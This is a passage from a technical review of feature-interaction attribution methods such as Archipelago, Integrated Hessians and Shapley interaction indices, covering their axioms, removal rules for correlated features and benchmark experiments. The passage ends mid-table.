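A(I) = f(x_I + x'_rest) − f(x') = v(I) − v(∅).

For {very, bad} in "not very bad", the first term is the output when a blank replaces "not". Tsang and colleagues call this isolation an "island effect", hence the name Archipelago.

The scores are complete if the sets don't interact with one another. The model is then a sum of separate parts, one for each set, plus a constant. Adding a set to the baseline changes only that set's part, so the changes add up to f(x) − f(x'). A threshold on the pairs can break completeness. In function B, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, all three pairs interact equally. If the user keeps only {1,2}, that set scores 2 and feature 3 scores 1, so the total omits c.

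The threshold can change the sign of the attribution shown for a word. In a film review example from Tsang and colleagues, "predictable" and "but" have negative attributions at a higher threshold. Lowering the threshold merges them with the phrase "jumps with style", and the merged set has a positive attribution.

Merging can also hide main effects. For x₁ + x₂ + εx₁x₂ at (1,1), Archipelago reports 1 for each feature if ε is 0, but a single score of 2 + ε for any nonzero ε, however small. The paper's proof of linearity avoids this problem by assuming that the two models being combined have the same sets.

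### The Set Attribution axiom

Tsang and colleagues also propose a new axiom, Set Attribution. If a model is a sum of parts that share no features, the attribution to each part's set of features must equal the value of that part. In x₁x₂ + x₃, the set {1,2} must receive x₁x₂ and feature 3 must receive x₃.

The axiom requires each part to be 0 for some input, but this doesn't determine how to divide constants between the parts. For example, x₁x₂ + x₃ can also be written as (x₁x₂ + 5) + (x₃ − 5). Both of these parts can be 0 too, so the axiom would require a second, conflicting set of scores. The proof that ArchAttribute satisfies the axiom uses a baseline at which every part is 0. Adding this condition to the axiom makes it consistent.

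Tsang and colleagues report that the Shapley interaction index (SII), STI, IH and Contextual Decomposition (CD) all violate Set Attribution. The appendix of their preprint argues this with one function:

ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 1) + ReLU(x₂) + 1.

This function is never below 1, so it can't be divided into parts that can each be 0, and the axiom doesn't apply to it. Dropping the final 1 makes the example work for SII and STI. With a baseline of −1/2 for features 1 and 3 and 0 for feature 2, and every input equal to 1, the axiom requires {1,3} to score 3, but both indices give the pair 3 − 3/2 − 3/2 + 0 = 0.

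The argument against CD relies on the final 1, which CD divides between the two parts. Without that 1, CD gives the required scores. A different function, ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂) − 1, does show a violation with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1). Its parts are ReLU(x₁ + 1) − 1 and ReLU(x₂), so each feature should score 1. CD splits the final −1 two to one between the features and gives 4/3 and 2/3.

The appendix states that feature 2 always scores 0 under IH because the method uses second derivatives, but IH's main effects also include a first-derivative term, which Janizek and colleagues mentioned in their preprint. If x₂ goes from 0 to 1, IH gives feature 2 a main effect of 1, as the axiom requires. However, IH does violate Set Attribution on x₁x₂ + x₃, because it gives the pair only half of x₁x₂.

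All four verdicts are correct, but no linear method that gives non-interacting pairs a score of 0 can satisfy Set Attribution, so the verdicts don't reveal a fault in SII or STI. In x₁ + x₂ + εx₁x₂ at (1,1), the axiom requires the pair to score 2 + ε. A linear method that gives the pair 0 in x₁ + x₂ must give it a fixed multiple of ε here, which can't equal 2 + ε for every ε. Adopting Set Attribution therefore presupposes that a score should include main effects.

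### "A bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie"

The best-known example in the dispute comes from Janizek and colleagues, who used IH to explain a sentiment model's prediction for "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Each adjective interacted negatively with "movie" but positively with the other adjectives. Tsang and colleagues found that both IH and STI gave positive scores to pairs such as "bad, awful", which they considered counter-intuitive because the words are clearly negative. ArchAttribute gave these pairs negative scores.

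Both signs can be right, as in an invented example where either of two adjectives alone scores −0.9, both together score −1.0 and a blank text scores 0. The group's contribution is −1.0, while the interaction is −1.0 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0 = +0.8. The interaction is positive because the second adjective lowers the score by 0.9 when added to a blank text but by only 0.1 when added after the first, a difference of 0.8.

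Janizek and colleagues call this saturation. One negative adjective is enough to make the phrase negative, and each additional one matters less. On their reading, the positive sign correctly describes how the model combines the words.

Tsang and colleagues want explanations to be coherent, meaning consistent with what people already believe. Otherwise, they argue, users may think a working model has failed. This is a reasonable concern about how to present a score. A user who sees "bad, awful: +0.8" without the main effects could easily mistake it for praise, especially since "not bad" also has a positive interaction. But agreement with prior belief is a poor test of whether a score describes the model correctly, since a model can combine words in ways people don't expect.

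The group score also leaves out information. These three invented models all give the pair −1.0:

| Model | Either adjective alone | Both | Interaction | Group contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adjective is almost enough | −0.9 | −1.0 | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Effects add up | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Both adjectives are needed | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Archipelago distinguishes the second model because ArchDetect finds no interaction and leaves the adjectives separate, at −0.5 each. It reports the same set with the same score for the first and third models, although they combine the words in opposite ways.

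The full sentence has four adjectives. If any two or more of them give −1.0, order-2 STI assigns −0.9 to each adjective and about +0.43 to each of the six pairs, for a total of −1.0. Archipelago merges all four adjectives into one set that scores −1.0. Its explanation is much easier to read but doesn't show that three of the four words are nearly redundant.

### The group Shapley value

Janizek and colleagues replied that ArchAttribute and IH measure different things, so comparing their scores is a mistake. Their argument uses the group Shapley value, which Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto introduced in 2007 as the generalised Shapley value. It is the Shapley value that a set S would get if its members merged into a single feature:

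G(S) = Σ over T ⊆ N∖S of [|T|! (d−|T|−|S|)! / (d−|S|+1)!] · [v(T∪S) − v(T)].

The weights are the same as SII's, but they apply to the group's whole marginal contribution instead of its discrete derivative.

Janizek and colleagues prove that ArchAttribute equals G(I) for any set I that interacts with nothing outside it. Adding such a set changes the output by the same amount whatever other features are present, so v(T∪I) − v(T) = v(I) − v(∅) for every T outside I. G(I) is a weighted average of these equal changes, with weights that sum to 1, so it also equals v(I) − v(∅), which is ArchAttribute.

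The proof works for any weights that sum to 1, so it doesn't link ArchAttribute to the Shapley weights in particular. It also requires separate sets. Without them the two values can differ, as for {1,2} in function B, where ArchAttribute gives 2 and the group Shapley value is 2 + c/2. Neither limit weakens the reply, because every such average is still a total contribution, not a measure of non-additivity.

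For a pair, the two kinds of score are linked by an exact equation:

G(ij) = SII(ij) + (Shapley value of i with j always absent) + (Shapley value of j with i always absent).

This follows from writing the discrete derivative as the pair's marginal contribution minus each feature's separate marginal contribution, then averaging all three terms with the same weights. For the two adjectives, this gives −1.0 = 0.8 − 0.9 − 0.9. Tsang and colleagues report the left-hand side, and SII is the first term on the right.

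Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, make the same distinction for group scores in general. They find that existing scores measure either a group's total worth or the synergy among its members. For an additive function, a total-worth score gives a group the sum of its members' effects, while a synergy score gives it 0.

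Even total-worth scores disagree when a group interacts with features outside it. Kępczyński and Skibski's example is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, again with baseline all zeros and input all ones:

| Group | Added to the baseline (ArchAttribute) | Removed from the input | Group Shapley value | SII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1,3} | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The set {1,2} interacts with nothing else, so the three totals agree. The set {1,3} contains one feature from each product, so adding it to the baseline contributes nothing, but removing it from the input eliminates both products. Kępczyński and Skibski object that the group Shapley value assigns the two groups equal importance. Their Union Shapley value removes the members one at a time and sums each member's Shapley value just before its removal, which gives {1,2} a score of 1/2 and {1,3} a score of 1.

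Tsang and colleagues themselves note that removing a set from the input also gives complete scores, provided the sets don't interact with each other. In that case, removal gives the same scores as ArchAttribute. In their tests, however, ArchAttribute matched human ratings of phrases considerably better than removal did, which is possible only if many of those phrases interacted with the rest of the sentence. The raters also scored each phrase's total sentiment rather than interactions alone, so the low correlations of IH and STI in the same test are weak evidence of how well those methods measure interactions.

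### What a zero means

A group that contains a null feature can have a non-zero group score. If f = x₁ and the model ignores feature 2, then at (1,1) ArchAttribute and the group Shapley value both give {1,2} a score of 1. An interaction index must give this pair 0. For group scores, Kępczyński and Skibski instead require that adding a null feature to a group leave the group's score unchanged. Exact detection would never group a null feature with other features, because all of the null feature's discrete derivatives are 0. But a user who scores a hand-picked phrase or image region may well include one.

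The opposite case is the exclusive-or function C, where the pair's interaction is −2 but its group score is 0. *Joint Shapley values* adopts an axiom that requires a score of 0 for a set that adds nothing to any set of other features, even if its members matter separately. It observes that interaction indices give such a set a negative score because its members counteract each other.

The same paper compares several indices on the majority function and reports a generalised Shapley value of 1/2 for each pair. The paper's own formula gives 1, which is correct for a bloc of two voters.

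### Choosing between the two scores

The group score measures how much a set of features together changed the prediction, while the interaction score measures how much one feature changes the effect of another. The two scores can rank groups differently. Janizek and colleagues use the example x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃x₄ at (1,1,1,1), where the only interaction is the 0.1 between features 3 and 4. Features 1 and 2 contribute 2 as a group but don't interact.

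Later work still mixes a group's interaction with the effects of its smaller subsets. Mehrotra and colleagues describe their score for a group of pixels as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, or Möbius coefficient, which would measure only the interaction. But their formula adds up non-negative scores for subsets of the group, without the alternating signs that would remove the smaller sets' effects. It therefore gives the pair in x₁ + x₂ a positive score, although the pair's Möbius coefficient is 0.

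The difference matters in medicine, for example. Janizek and colleagues explained a model that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, and found a strong negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin. The predicted response to the combination is weaker than the sum of the drugs' separate effects. Knowing this helps a researcher looking for drugs that strengthen each other, but it doesn't mean the combination works badly. A doctor choosing a treatment would need the group score, which could still be high because venetoclax is effective on its own.

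## Correlated features and the choice of how to remove a feature

The axioms constrain what an interaction index does with the value function v, but leave open how to compute v from a model that needs a value for every input. Gevaert and Saeys list ten ways to remove a feature. These four cover most of the dispute:

- **Fixed baseline:** absent features take their values from x'.
- **Averaging over the data:** absent features take their values from a randomly drawn row of the data, and v(S) is the average output over many such rows.
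- **Conditional averaging:** the same, but using only rows that match x on the features in S.
- **Causal intervention:** v(S) is the expected output after someone sets the features in S to their values in x, letting the change spread to other features.

### A model that ignores one of its features

Suppose the model is f = x₁ and the input is (1,1). In the data, both features are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

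Under conditional averaging, v(∅) is 0, the mean of x₁. Both v(1) and v(1,2) are 1, because x₁ is known to be 1. v(2) is 0.8, the expected value of x₁ when only x₂ = 1 is known. The pair's discrete derivative is 1 − 1 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.8. With only two features, the Shapley interaction index, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap all return −0.8. The Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.4, although the model never uses feature 2.

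None of these indices violates the null axiom, because feature 2 is not null in v. Adding it to the empty set raises v from 0 to 0.8. With a baseline of (0,0), or with averaging over the data, the four values of v are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the pair and feature 2 both score 0.

The score of −0.8 measures how much the information in the two features overlaps. Learning that x₁ = 1 raises the expected output by 1 if nothing else is known, but by only 0.2 if x₂ is already known. If the two features are exact copies, the score at (1,1) is −1.

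Gevaert and Saeys work through similar examples, but two of their printed results have the wrong sign. For f = x₁ at the input (0,1), with correlation σ, feature 2's Shapley value is σ/2, not −σ/2. For f = x₁ + x₂, the pair score is −σ(x₁ + x₂), not σ. This additive model therefore gets a pair score of −1.6 at (1,1) when σ = 0.8.

The table gives the pair scores for three models at (1,1), all with a correlation of 0.8.

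| Removal rule | x₁ | x₁ + x₂ | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Baseline (−1,−1) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Averaging over the data | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Conditional averaging | −0.8 | −1.6 | 0.2 |
| Causal intervention, if feature 2 causes feature 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Causal intervention, if feature 1 causes feature 2 | 0 | −0.8 | 1 |

### How the baseline changes the score

For the function x₁x₂ with a fixed baseline b, the pair score is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂), which is a case of a formula in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024). At the input (1,1) with baseline (−1,−1), the pair score is 2 × 2 = 4. The output is 1 at both the baseline and the input, so there is no change to explain, and the two main effects of −2 cancel the 4. With baseline (2,0), the pair score is −1. The baseline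 can therefore change the sign of an interaction as well as its size, and none of these scores violates an axiom.

Averaging over the data means averaging the fixed-baseline scores over baselines drawn from the data, as Expected Hessians does. Here the average of (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂) is 1 plus the correlation, or 1.8. So this rule gives unused features no interaction score, but correlation still affects the size of a real interaction. Drawing each absent feature's value from a different row removes that effect and gives a score of 1.

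Sometimes the question determines the baseline. *Aumann-SHAP* explains what would change if a loan applicant with no checking account and a poor credit history improved on both counts. The baseline is the applicant's current record, so nobody has to choose a value to represent an absent feature.

A blank text is harder to justify as a baseline. Fumagalli and colleagues explain a sentiment model that gives "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" about 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1. The model's baseline score is about 0.54, so complete scores divide only 0.28 among the words. A reader who assumed a neutral baseline would misread all the scores.

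### Fidelity to the model or to the data

Sarpong and Commey describe two positions on conditional averaging. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that it confuses association with causation, and they recommended averaging over the data for almost all uses. Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite view for risk management, objecting that averaging over the data evaluates the model at inputs that never occur and so produces implausibly large scores for highly correlated features.

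A small example supports the second position. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. The models x₁ and x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)² then agree on every input that can occur. But with baseline (0,0), the pair's interaction score is 0 in the first model and −2c in the second, because the models differ at (1,0) and (0,1). Training does little to constrain a model at such inputs, so c could be almost anything. Conditional averaging gives −1 for both models.

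There is also an argument for crediting a feature the model does not use. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses conditional averaging, and cites the argument that its scores reflect how much the model depends on the information a feature carries. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate and describes the choice as a catch-22, because conditional averaging requires an additional model of how the features are related, while the alternative runs the original model on data unlike anything it was trained on.

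*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice between the two rules should depend on the application. Someone debugging a model wants to know which inputs it uses, while someone studying the biology behind a blood cancer may care more about which genes carry information. According to *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023), conditional averaging identified more of the true underlying variables in the blood cancer case. That paper proposes splitting each Shapley value into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between features, and reporting both. In the example above, feature 2's entire 0.4 comes from dependence.

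This compromise is persuasive for single features, but for interaction scores, conditional averaging can also hide an interaction that the model contains. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses the function x₁ + x₁x₂. With standardised Gaussian features and correlation ρ, the conditional pair score at (1,1) is 1 − 2ρ. The score is 1 for independent features, 0 at ρ = 0.5 and −0.6 at ρ = 0.8, even though the x₁x₂ term in the model stays the same.

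The same effect appears across the data, where the covariance between the interaction term and the output is 1 − 4ρ², which also reaches 0 at ρ = 0.5. *InstaSHAP* reports that the interaction stops being positively correlated with the output at this point. Beyond it, adding the interaction term to a model on its own makes the predictions worse. The paper handles this by reading the term together with the other effects that accompany it. That works for prediction, but the pair score alone no longer shows whether the model combines the two features.

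With strong correlation, conditional scores may barely distinguish used features from unused ones. Fumagalli and colleagues tested the function

2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

with a fourth feature that it ignores, at the input (1,1,1,1). With all correlations at 0.9, they found equally high effects for all four features when each was the only one present. The formula gives 6.5 for each of the first three and 6.4 for the fourth. When a feature is added last, its effect is at most about 0.14, because the other three have already revealed almost everything about it.

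Some removal rules are designed to avoid unrealistic inputs without using the full conditional distribution. Gevaert and Saeys list one that multiplies the output by the probability density of the filled-in input. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) restricts the average to the region that the data occupy. Under both rules, a feature that the model doesn't use can still change v. If realistic inputs all have x₁ close to x₂, setting x₂ to 1 also restricts x₁ to values near 1, so v changes even for f = x₁, which ignores x₂.

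### What an intervention changes

"Causal intervention" can refer to two different rules, which the same 2023 paper separates. Janzing and colleagues intervene on the model's inputs. Changing one input leaves the others unchanged, so this rule is identical to averaging over the data. The other rule is to intervene on the real-world features, where changing one can cause another to change.

For f = x₁, the second version depends on why the features are correlated. If feature 2 causes feature 1, setting x₂ to 1 raises the expected value of x₁ to 0.8. Once x₁ is also set, x₂ has no further effect, so the pair scores −0.8. If feature 1 causes feature 2, or a hidden third variable causes both, setting x₂ does not change x₁ and the pair scores 0. All three causal structures fit the same Gaussian data equally well, so more observational data would not show which score is right.

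Witter and colleagues use this version and give a score of 0 to every feature with no causal path to the outcome. In their experiments, they learn the causal graph from data, which leaves the direction of some arrows open, and then use a greedy procedure to choose those directions. That is acceptable for testing how accurately an algorithm computes the scores, which is their purpose. In an explanation of a real decision, however, an arbitrary choice of direction could determine whether a pair scores −0.8 or 0.

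Even with the right causal graph, hidden causes can make it impossible to work out the effect of an intervention from observational data. Witter and colleagues prove that if the effect of intervening on each single feature can be worked out, so can the effect of intervening on any larger set. Users therefore need to check only the single features.

### Stating the axioms for the model

To address this, Gevaert and Saeys restate the axioms in terms of f. Their functional null axiom requires a score of 0 for every set containing a feature that f does not depend on. Their functional dummy axiom covers a feature that enters f only through a separate additive term. Every set containing that feature and at least one other must score 0, and the feature's individual score may depend only on the feature's value. They offer these axioms as descriptions of what a method guarantees, not as requirements,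 because some users want to measure indirect influence.

Gevaert and Saeys use functional decomposition to find out which methods satisfy the axioms. It writes f as a sum of components, one for each set of features. The component for a set S is the model with all features outside S removed, minus the components of every smaller subset of S. For f = x₁ under conditional averaging, the component for {1} is x₁, the one for {2} is 0.8x₂ and the one for the pair is −0.8x₂. They add up to x₁. Gevaert and Saeys prove that every such decomposition comes from some removal rule.

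Statisticians call this procedure functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). Fumagalli and colleagues show that its components, evaluated at the input, are the Möbius coefficients of v. The synergy functions of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn are the components for a fixed baseline. An interaction method that explains a model's output therefore involves two separate choices: the removal rule, which determines the components, and the index, which determines how to divide them among the sets it scores. The uniqueness theorems for Faith-Shap and competing indices cover only the choice of index.

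A method satisfies the functional null axiom if its index satisfies the null axiom for v and removing an unused feature never changes v, whatever else is absent. For each removal rule, this works out as follows:

| Removal rule | When an unused feature is null in v |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Always |
| Averaging over the data | Always |
| Conditional averaging | When the feature is independent of all the others |
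| Intervention on the model's inputs | Always |
| Intervention on real-world features | When the feature does not causally affect any feature the model uses |

Under conditional averaging, an unused feature is guaranteed to be null in every model only if it is independent of the other features; zero correlation is not enough. If x₁ is symmetric around 0 and x₂ = x₁², the two are uncorrelated, and feature 2 is null for f = x₁. But it is not null for f = x₁², because x₂ determines the output.

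Retraining, another rule on Gevaert and Saeys' list, fits a new model without the missing features. It has the same problem as conditional averaging, since a model trained without x₁ will use x₂ in its place.

If the index and the removal rule are both linear, the functional null axiom also rules out false interactions, just as linearity and the null axiom do for v. This is why the first three rows of the earlier table show 0 for x₁ + x₂. The axiom doesn't determine the size of a real interaction, so those rows can give different values for one (1, 4 and 1.8).

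Fumagalli and colleagues give conditions under which the choice matters less. For a linear model, averaging over the data is equivalent to using the mean as the baseline. If the features are independent, conditional averaging is equivalent to averaging over the data. If the model is also multilinear, meaning linear in each feature separately, all three agree when the baseline is the mean.

TreeSHAP, a method for decision trees, can approximate conditional averages with a rule that violates implementation invariance. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the training data. Suppose f = x₁x₂, where both features are 1 in 40% of the data, both are 0 in another 40%, and each mixed case makes up 10%. At (1,1), a tree that splits on feature 1 first gives v(1) = 0.8 and v(2) = 0.5. A tree that splits on feature 2 first computes the same function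 but reverses the two values, so the main effects depend on the order of the splits.

### What a negative score can mean

Even when the features are independent and everyone agrees on the removal rule, a negative pair score has more than one explanation. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares two functions of independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first outputs 1 if either feature is above 0.5 (OR), and the second only if both are (AND). Averaging over the data gives these values:

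| | OR, both features high | AND, feature 1 high and feature 2 low |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| v(1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| v(2) | 1 | 0 |
| v(1,2) | 1 | 0 |
| Pair score | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Effect of feature 1 alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effect of feature 2 alone | 0.25 | −0.25 |

In the OR case, the features substitute for each other, since either one is enough. In the AND case, the low value of feature 2 prevents feature 1 from having an effect. A doctor would act differently on "either drug would do" and "this drug can't work here", but the pair score and feature 1's own effect are the same in both cases.

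The last row of the table separates the two cases, so the pair score is ambiguous only when read alone. Oh tested this on three types of trained model. Labels based only on feature 1's main effect and the pair score never identified substitution or switching off. Their accuracy of 0 is partly due to the scoring, because always guessing "substitution" would have got every substitution case right. Adding the sign of feature 2's main effect raised accuracy to about 99% for substitution and 75% for switching off.

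That fix requires knowing which feature is the partner. Oh's own method instead compares a feature's effect alone, its effect when all the others are present, and the effect of the others without it. It classified 86–88% of all cases correctly. The same comparison using Shapley interaction scores classified 84–91% correctly, depending on the exact rule, so a full order-2 explanation already contained the information needed.

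Conditional averaging adds a third possible cause. In the first example, f = x₁ gave the pair a value of −0.8, and Oh's rules would label both features redundant. That is a fair description of the data, but the model does not substitute one feature for the other, because it uses only x₁.

Occasionally, the sign of an interaction identifies its cause. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a model of California house prices, taking v(S) to be the variance in its predictions after averaging out the features outside S. They found a negative interaction between latitude and longitude. With independent features, every Möbius coefficient of this v is a variance and can't be negative, so the negative value must come from dependence among the features.

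For ordinary predictions, the sign also depends on the reference data. If the features are independent and the method averages over the data, a term c·x₁x₂ gives the pair a score of c(x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the features' means. A term with a negative coefficient can therefore produce a positive score, as Oh points out. If c = −1 and both means are 0.5, the input (0.9, 0.1) gets +0.16 and (0.9, 0.9) gets −0.16.

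## Experiments comparing the methods

If the axioms matter in practice, methods that satisfy more of them should be better at finding a model's interactions. The experiments offer limited evidence on this because most compare complete methods, which differ in sampling, baselines and the computation they require as well as in the axioms they satisfy. The experiments also need a list of true interactions to check against, and nobody has one for a large trained network.

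### Removing interactions and retraining

Janizek and colleagues built a task with known interactions. Each data point had ten independent Gaussian features, and the label was a weighted sum of 20 terms, each involving one of the 45 possible pairs. They made five versions of the data, with terms of the form tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ), cos(xᵢ + xⱼ), xᵢxⱼ, max(xᵢ, xⱼ) or min(xᵢ, xⱼ). A small ReLU network explained over 99% of the variance in the label.

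Janizek and colleagues then adapted an existing test called Remove and Retrain. Each method ranked the pairs for every data point. The researchers removed the top-ranked interaction by multiplying its term in the label by random noise, retrained the network five times, measured its error, and moved on to the next interaction. The error rises fastest for a method that ranks the largest terms first.

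Integrated Hessians (IH) beat ArchDetect, Neural Interaction Detection (NID), Contextual Decomposition and the input Hessian on all five kinds of term. IH did about as well as the Shapley interaction index (SII) and the Shapley-Taylor index (STI). The three best methods satisfy most of the axioms in the paper's own comparison, so these results look like evidence for the axioms.

The design can't support that reading. The label contained no interactions of three or more features, so SII and STI give every pair the same score on a perfectly fitted model. Completeness can't affect the result either, because the experiment only uses the scores to rank interactions for removal, and multiplying every pair score by ten wouldn't change the ranking.

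ArchDetect probably did worse because it divides by the distances the two features have moved, which is unrelated to the axioms. After this division, a term α·xᵢxⱼ gets a score of α² at every data point. A pair with α = 0.08 and both features at 0.1 therefore ranks above a pair with α = 0.04 and features at 2 and 1, although the second term is 100 times larger. Without the division, ArchDetect would rank the pairs exactly as the absolute value of SII does. NID had a similar problem, since it produces one ranking for the whole dataset while the largest term changes from one data point to the next.

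The noise can also remove main effects along with the interaction. With a baseline of zero, max(xᵢ, xⱼ) at (2, −1) has a discrete derivative of 2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 0, so SII and STI give the pair a score of 0. Yet the term adds 2α to the label, and methods score better on the benchmark if they remove it early. Janizek and colleagues rejected deleting both features of a pair because this mixes main effects with interactions. Their procedure avoids this problem for products, but not for the other four kinds of term.

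The experiments on the product data also compared four baselines for IH. Two were single points, one with every feature at its minimum observed value and the other chosen at random within the observed ranges. The other two averaged over many baselines, one drawing them from those ranges and the other from the training data. Both averages did better than either single point, and averaging over baselines from the training data did best.

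For products, this follows from the algebra. The IH score is proportional to α(xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ), where b is the baseline. Averaged over independent baselines with mean zero, the score is proportional to α·xᵢxⱼ, the term that the noise disrupts. With a baseline of −3 for each feature, a pair whose features are both 0 gets a score proportional to 9α, even though its term in the label is 0. The experiment shows how much the baseline can matter when the method and its axioms stay the same, but it doesn't show that averaging is better for every question.

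Janizek and colleagues also tested whether IH responds to what a model has learned. They trained a network on all ten pairwise products of five features, then compared its interactions with those of an untrained network and of one trained on shuffled labels. The rank correlation was 0 in both cases, so IH does not produce much the same interactions for every model. Random numbers would also pass this test, so it provides little evidence of accuracy.

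### Interactions among twenty features

ArchDetect did much better in the tests that its own developers designed. Tsang and colleagues used four functions of 40 features, with every feature at −1 in the baseline and 1 in the input. The first function adds up pairwise products and single features. The other three contain conjunctions, which equal 1 if every feature in a group has a specified value and −1 otherwise:

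- **F2** has two overlapping conjunctions of 20 features, both requiring input values.
- **F3** is the same, except that the first conjunction requires baseline values.
- **F4** replaces the first conjunction with a smaller one that requires features 1 and 2 to have their input values and feature 3 its baseline value.

The table shows each method's AUC, the probability that a truly interacting pair ranks above a non-interacting one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

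| Method | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| STI | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| SII | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| NID | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| IH | 1.0 | – | – | – |

IH has no scores for the last three functions because they aren't differentiable. Tsang and colleagues say the other failures occurred because the methods were not designed to detect these interactions. This can't be right for SII and STI, because their exact values would give an AUC of 1.0 on F2. Each conjunction in F2 is a constant plus a pure interaction of size 2 among 20 features. Exact SII gives every pair within a conjunction at least 2/19, and exact STI gives it at least 4/380, while both give every non-interacting pair exactly 0.

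The low figures must come from estimation. Evaluating all combinations of 40 features would take about a trillion model outputs, so software has to sample. STI's usual estimator adds the features in random orders. In each order, the only pair from a 20-feature conjunction to get a non-zero result is the last two members added. If the estimator found about 34 of the 335 interacting pairs in F2 and left the others tied at zero, the AUC would be 0.55.

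The same reasoning explains the AUC of 0.78 on F3. A conjunction that requires baseline values fails as soon as one member changes, so its pairs have non-zero derivatives when few features are present. Each random order therefore yields non-zero values for 19 pairs instead of one. An estimate that found all 190 pairs in that conjunction and none of the other 145 would have an AUC of 0.78.

The functions suit ArchDetect because every interacting pair in F2, F3 and F4 has a non-zero derivative in at least one of ArchDetect's two contexts, the full and the empty one. Tsang and colleagues say they chose interactions suited to these contexts. A conjunction that requires two input values and two baseline values would reverse the result. ArchDetect would find only two of the conjunction's six pairs, for an AUC of 0.67 if the model also contains additive features, while exact SII would find all six.

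The experiment shows that two well-chosen model contexts can be more informative than many random ones when an interaction involves most of the features. This is a useful result about search, and it holds even though ArchDetect violates linearity and completeness.

Tsang and colleagues also tested whether two contexts are enough for the language model BERT and the image classifier ResNet152. They added random contexts one at a time and checked how many of the top five or ten pairs stayed the same. The overlap was very low when they added the second context, then jumped with the third and stabilised. They take this as support for stopping at two. But each new context has less weight in the average than the last, so some stabilisation would occur anyway. The low overlap at the second step is more informative, because it means the full and empty contexts give quite different top pairs.

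Oh compared pair detectors on synthetic functions and, separately, on models fitted to data from those functions. Oh's pair score is an average discrete derivative in a single context, with all other features present. On fitted models, 86–91% of its top-ranked pairs were correct, compared with 91–95% for dedicated interaction indices, including a complete version of SII. The indices' small advantage may come from averaging over more contexts. It can't come from completeness, because at order 2 the complete version changes only the main effects and keeps SII's pair scores.

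### Agreement with human annotations

Tsang and colleagues compared explanations of real models with human labels. For BERT, they used film reviews in which people had rated the sentiment of individual words and phrases. For ResNet152, they used photographs with labelled objects, and measured whether an explanation gave higher scores to image segments showing the predicted class. The table gives correlations for text and AUC for images, based on the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores.

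| Method | Words | Phrases | Image segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.745 | 0.836 | 0.919 |
| Sampling Occlusion | 0.670 | 0.794 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.473 | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| STI | 0.657 | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| SII | 0.160 | −0.018 | 0.530 |
| IH | – | 0.128 | – |

Satisfying an axiom didn't guarantee better results in these experiments. Sampling Occlusion, a method for sequences of words, violates completeness but agrees with people better than Integrated Gradients, STI and IH, which satisfy it. The phrase ratings favour methods that score total effects, because people had rated total sentiment. When SII, STI and IH couldn't handle larger groups, Tsang and colleagues ran them only on pairs, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

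In the column for single words, STI's 0.657 should match either ArchAttribute's 0.745 or SII's 0.160, but it matches neither. ArchAttribute scores a word by adding it to a blank text, as STI does for main effects at order 2 or above. At order 1, STI and SII are both the Shapley value. Sampling error or some other difference in the set-up must account for at least part of the gap.

A method can agree with people without being faithful to the model. One that ignored BERT and looked up each word in a sentiment dictionary could score well. And if an image classifier recognises boats mainly by the water around them, a faithful explanation would highlight the water and get a low AUC. The test is more informative about fidelity when there is independent evidence that the model makes predictions the way people do, and high accuracy on film reviews is only weak evidence of that.

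### The cost of an accurate estimate

People often choose a method based on its computing time. Janizek and colleagues timed the computation of all pairwise scores for 1,000 inputs to a five-layer network. They estimated that a sampled version of SII would take about 1,000 hours with 500 features, even with only 200 samples. IH was also faster than several heuristic methods at that size, because graphics processors can compute many second derivatives in parallel.

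Their theoretical comparison, however, overstates the computation SII and STI require, because it counts 2^d model outputs separately for each of roughly d² pairs. All pairs can share the same 2^d outputs, so 14 features need 16,384 outputs, not 3.2 million. The number of outputs still grows exponentially with d, but sharing them makes exact scores practical for short texts and tables with few columns.

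Tsai and colleagues used such small inputs to measure how quickly estimates approach the exact scores. They explained BERT's predictions for 50 film reviews of 15 words each, and a tree model's predictions for a bank's marketing data, which has 17 features. The table shows how many model outputs each index needed before the average squared error of its pair scores fell below 0.001.

| Index | Film reviews | Bank marketing |
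|---|---|---|
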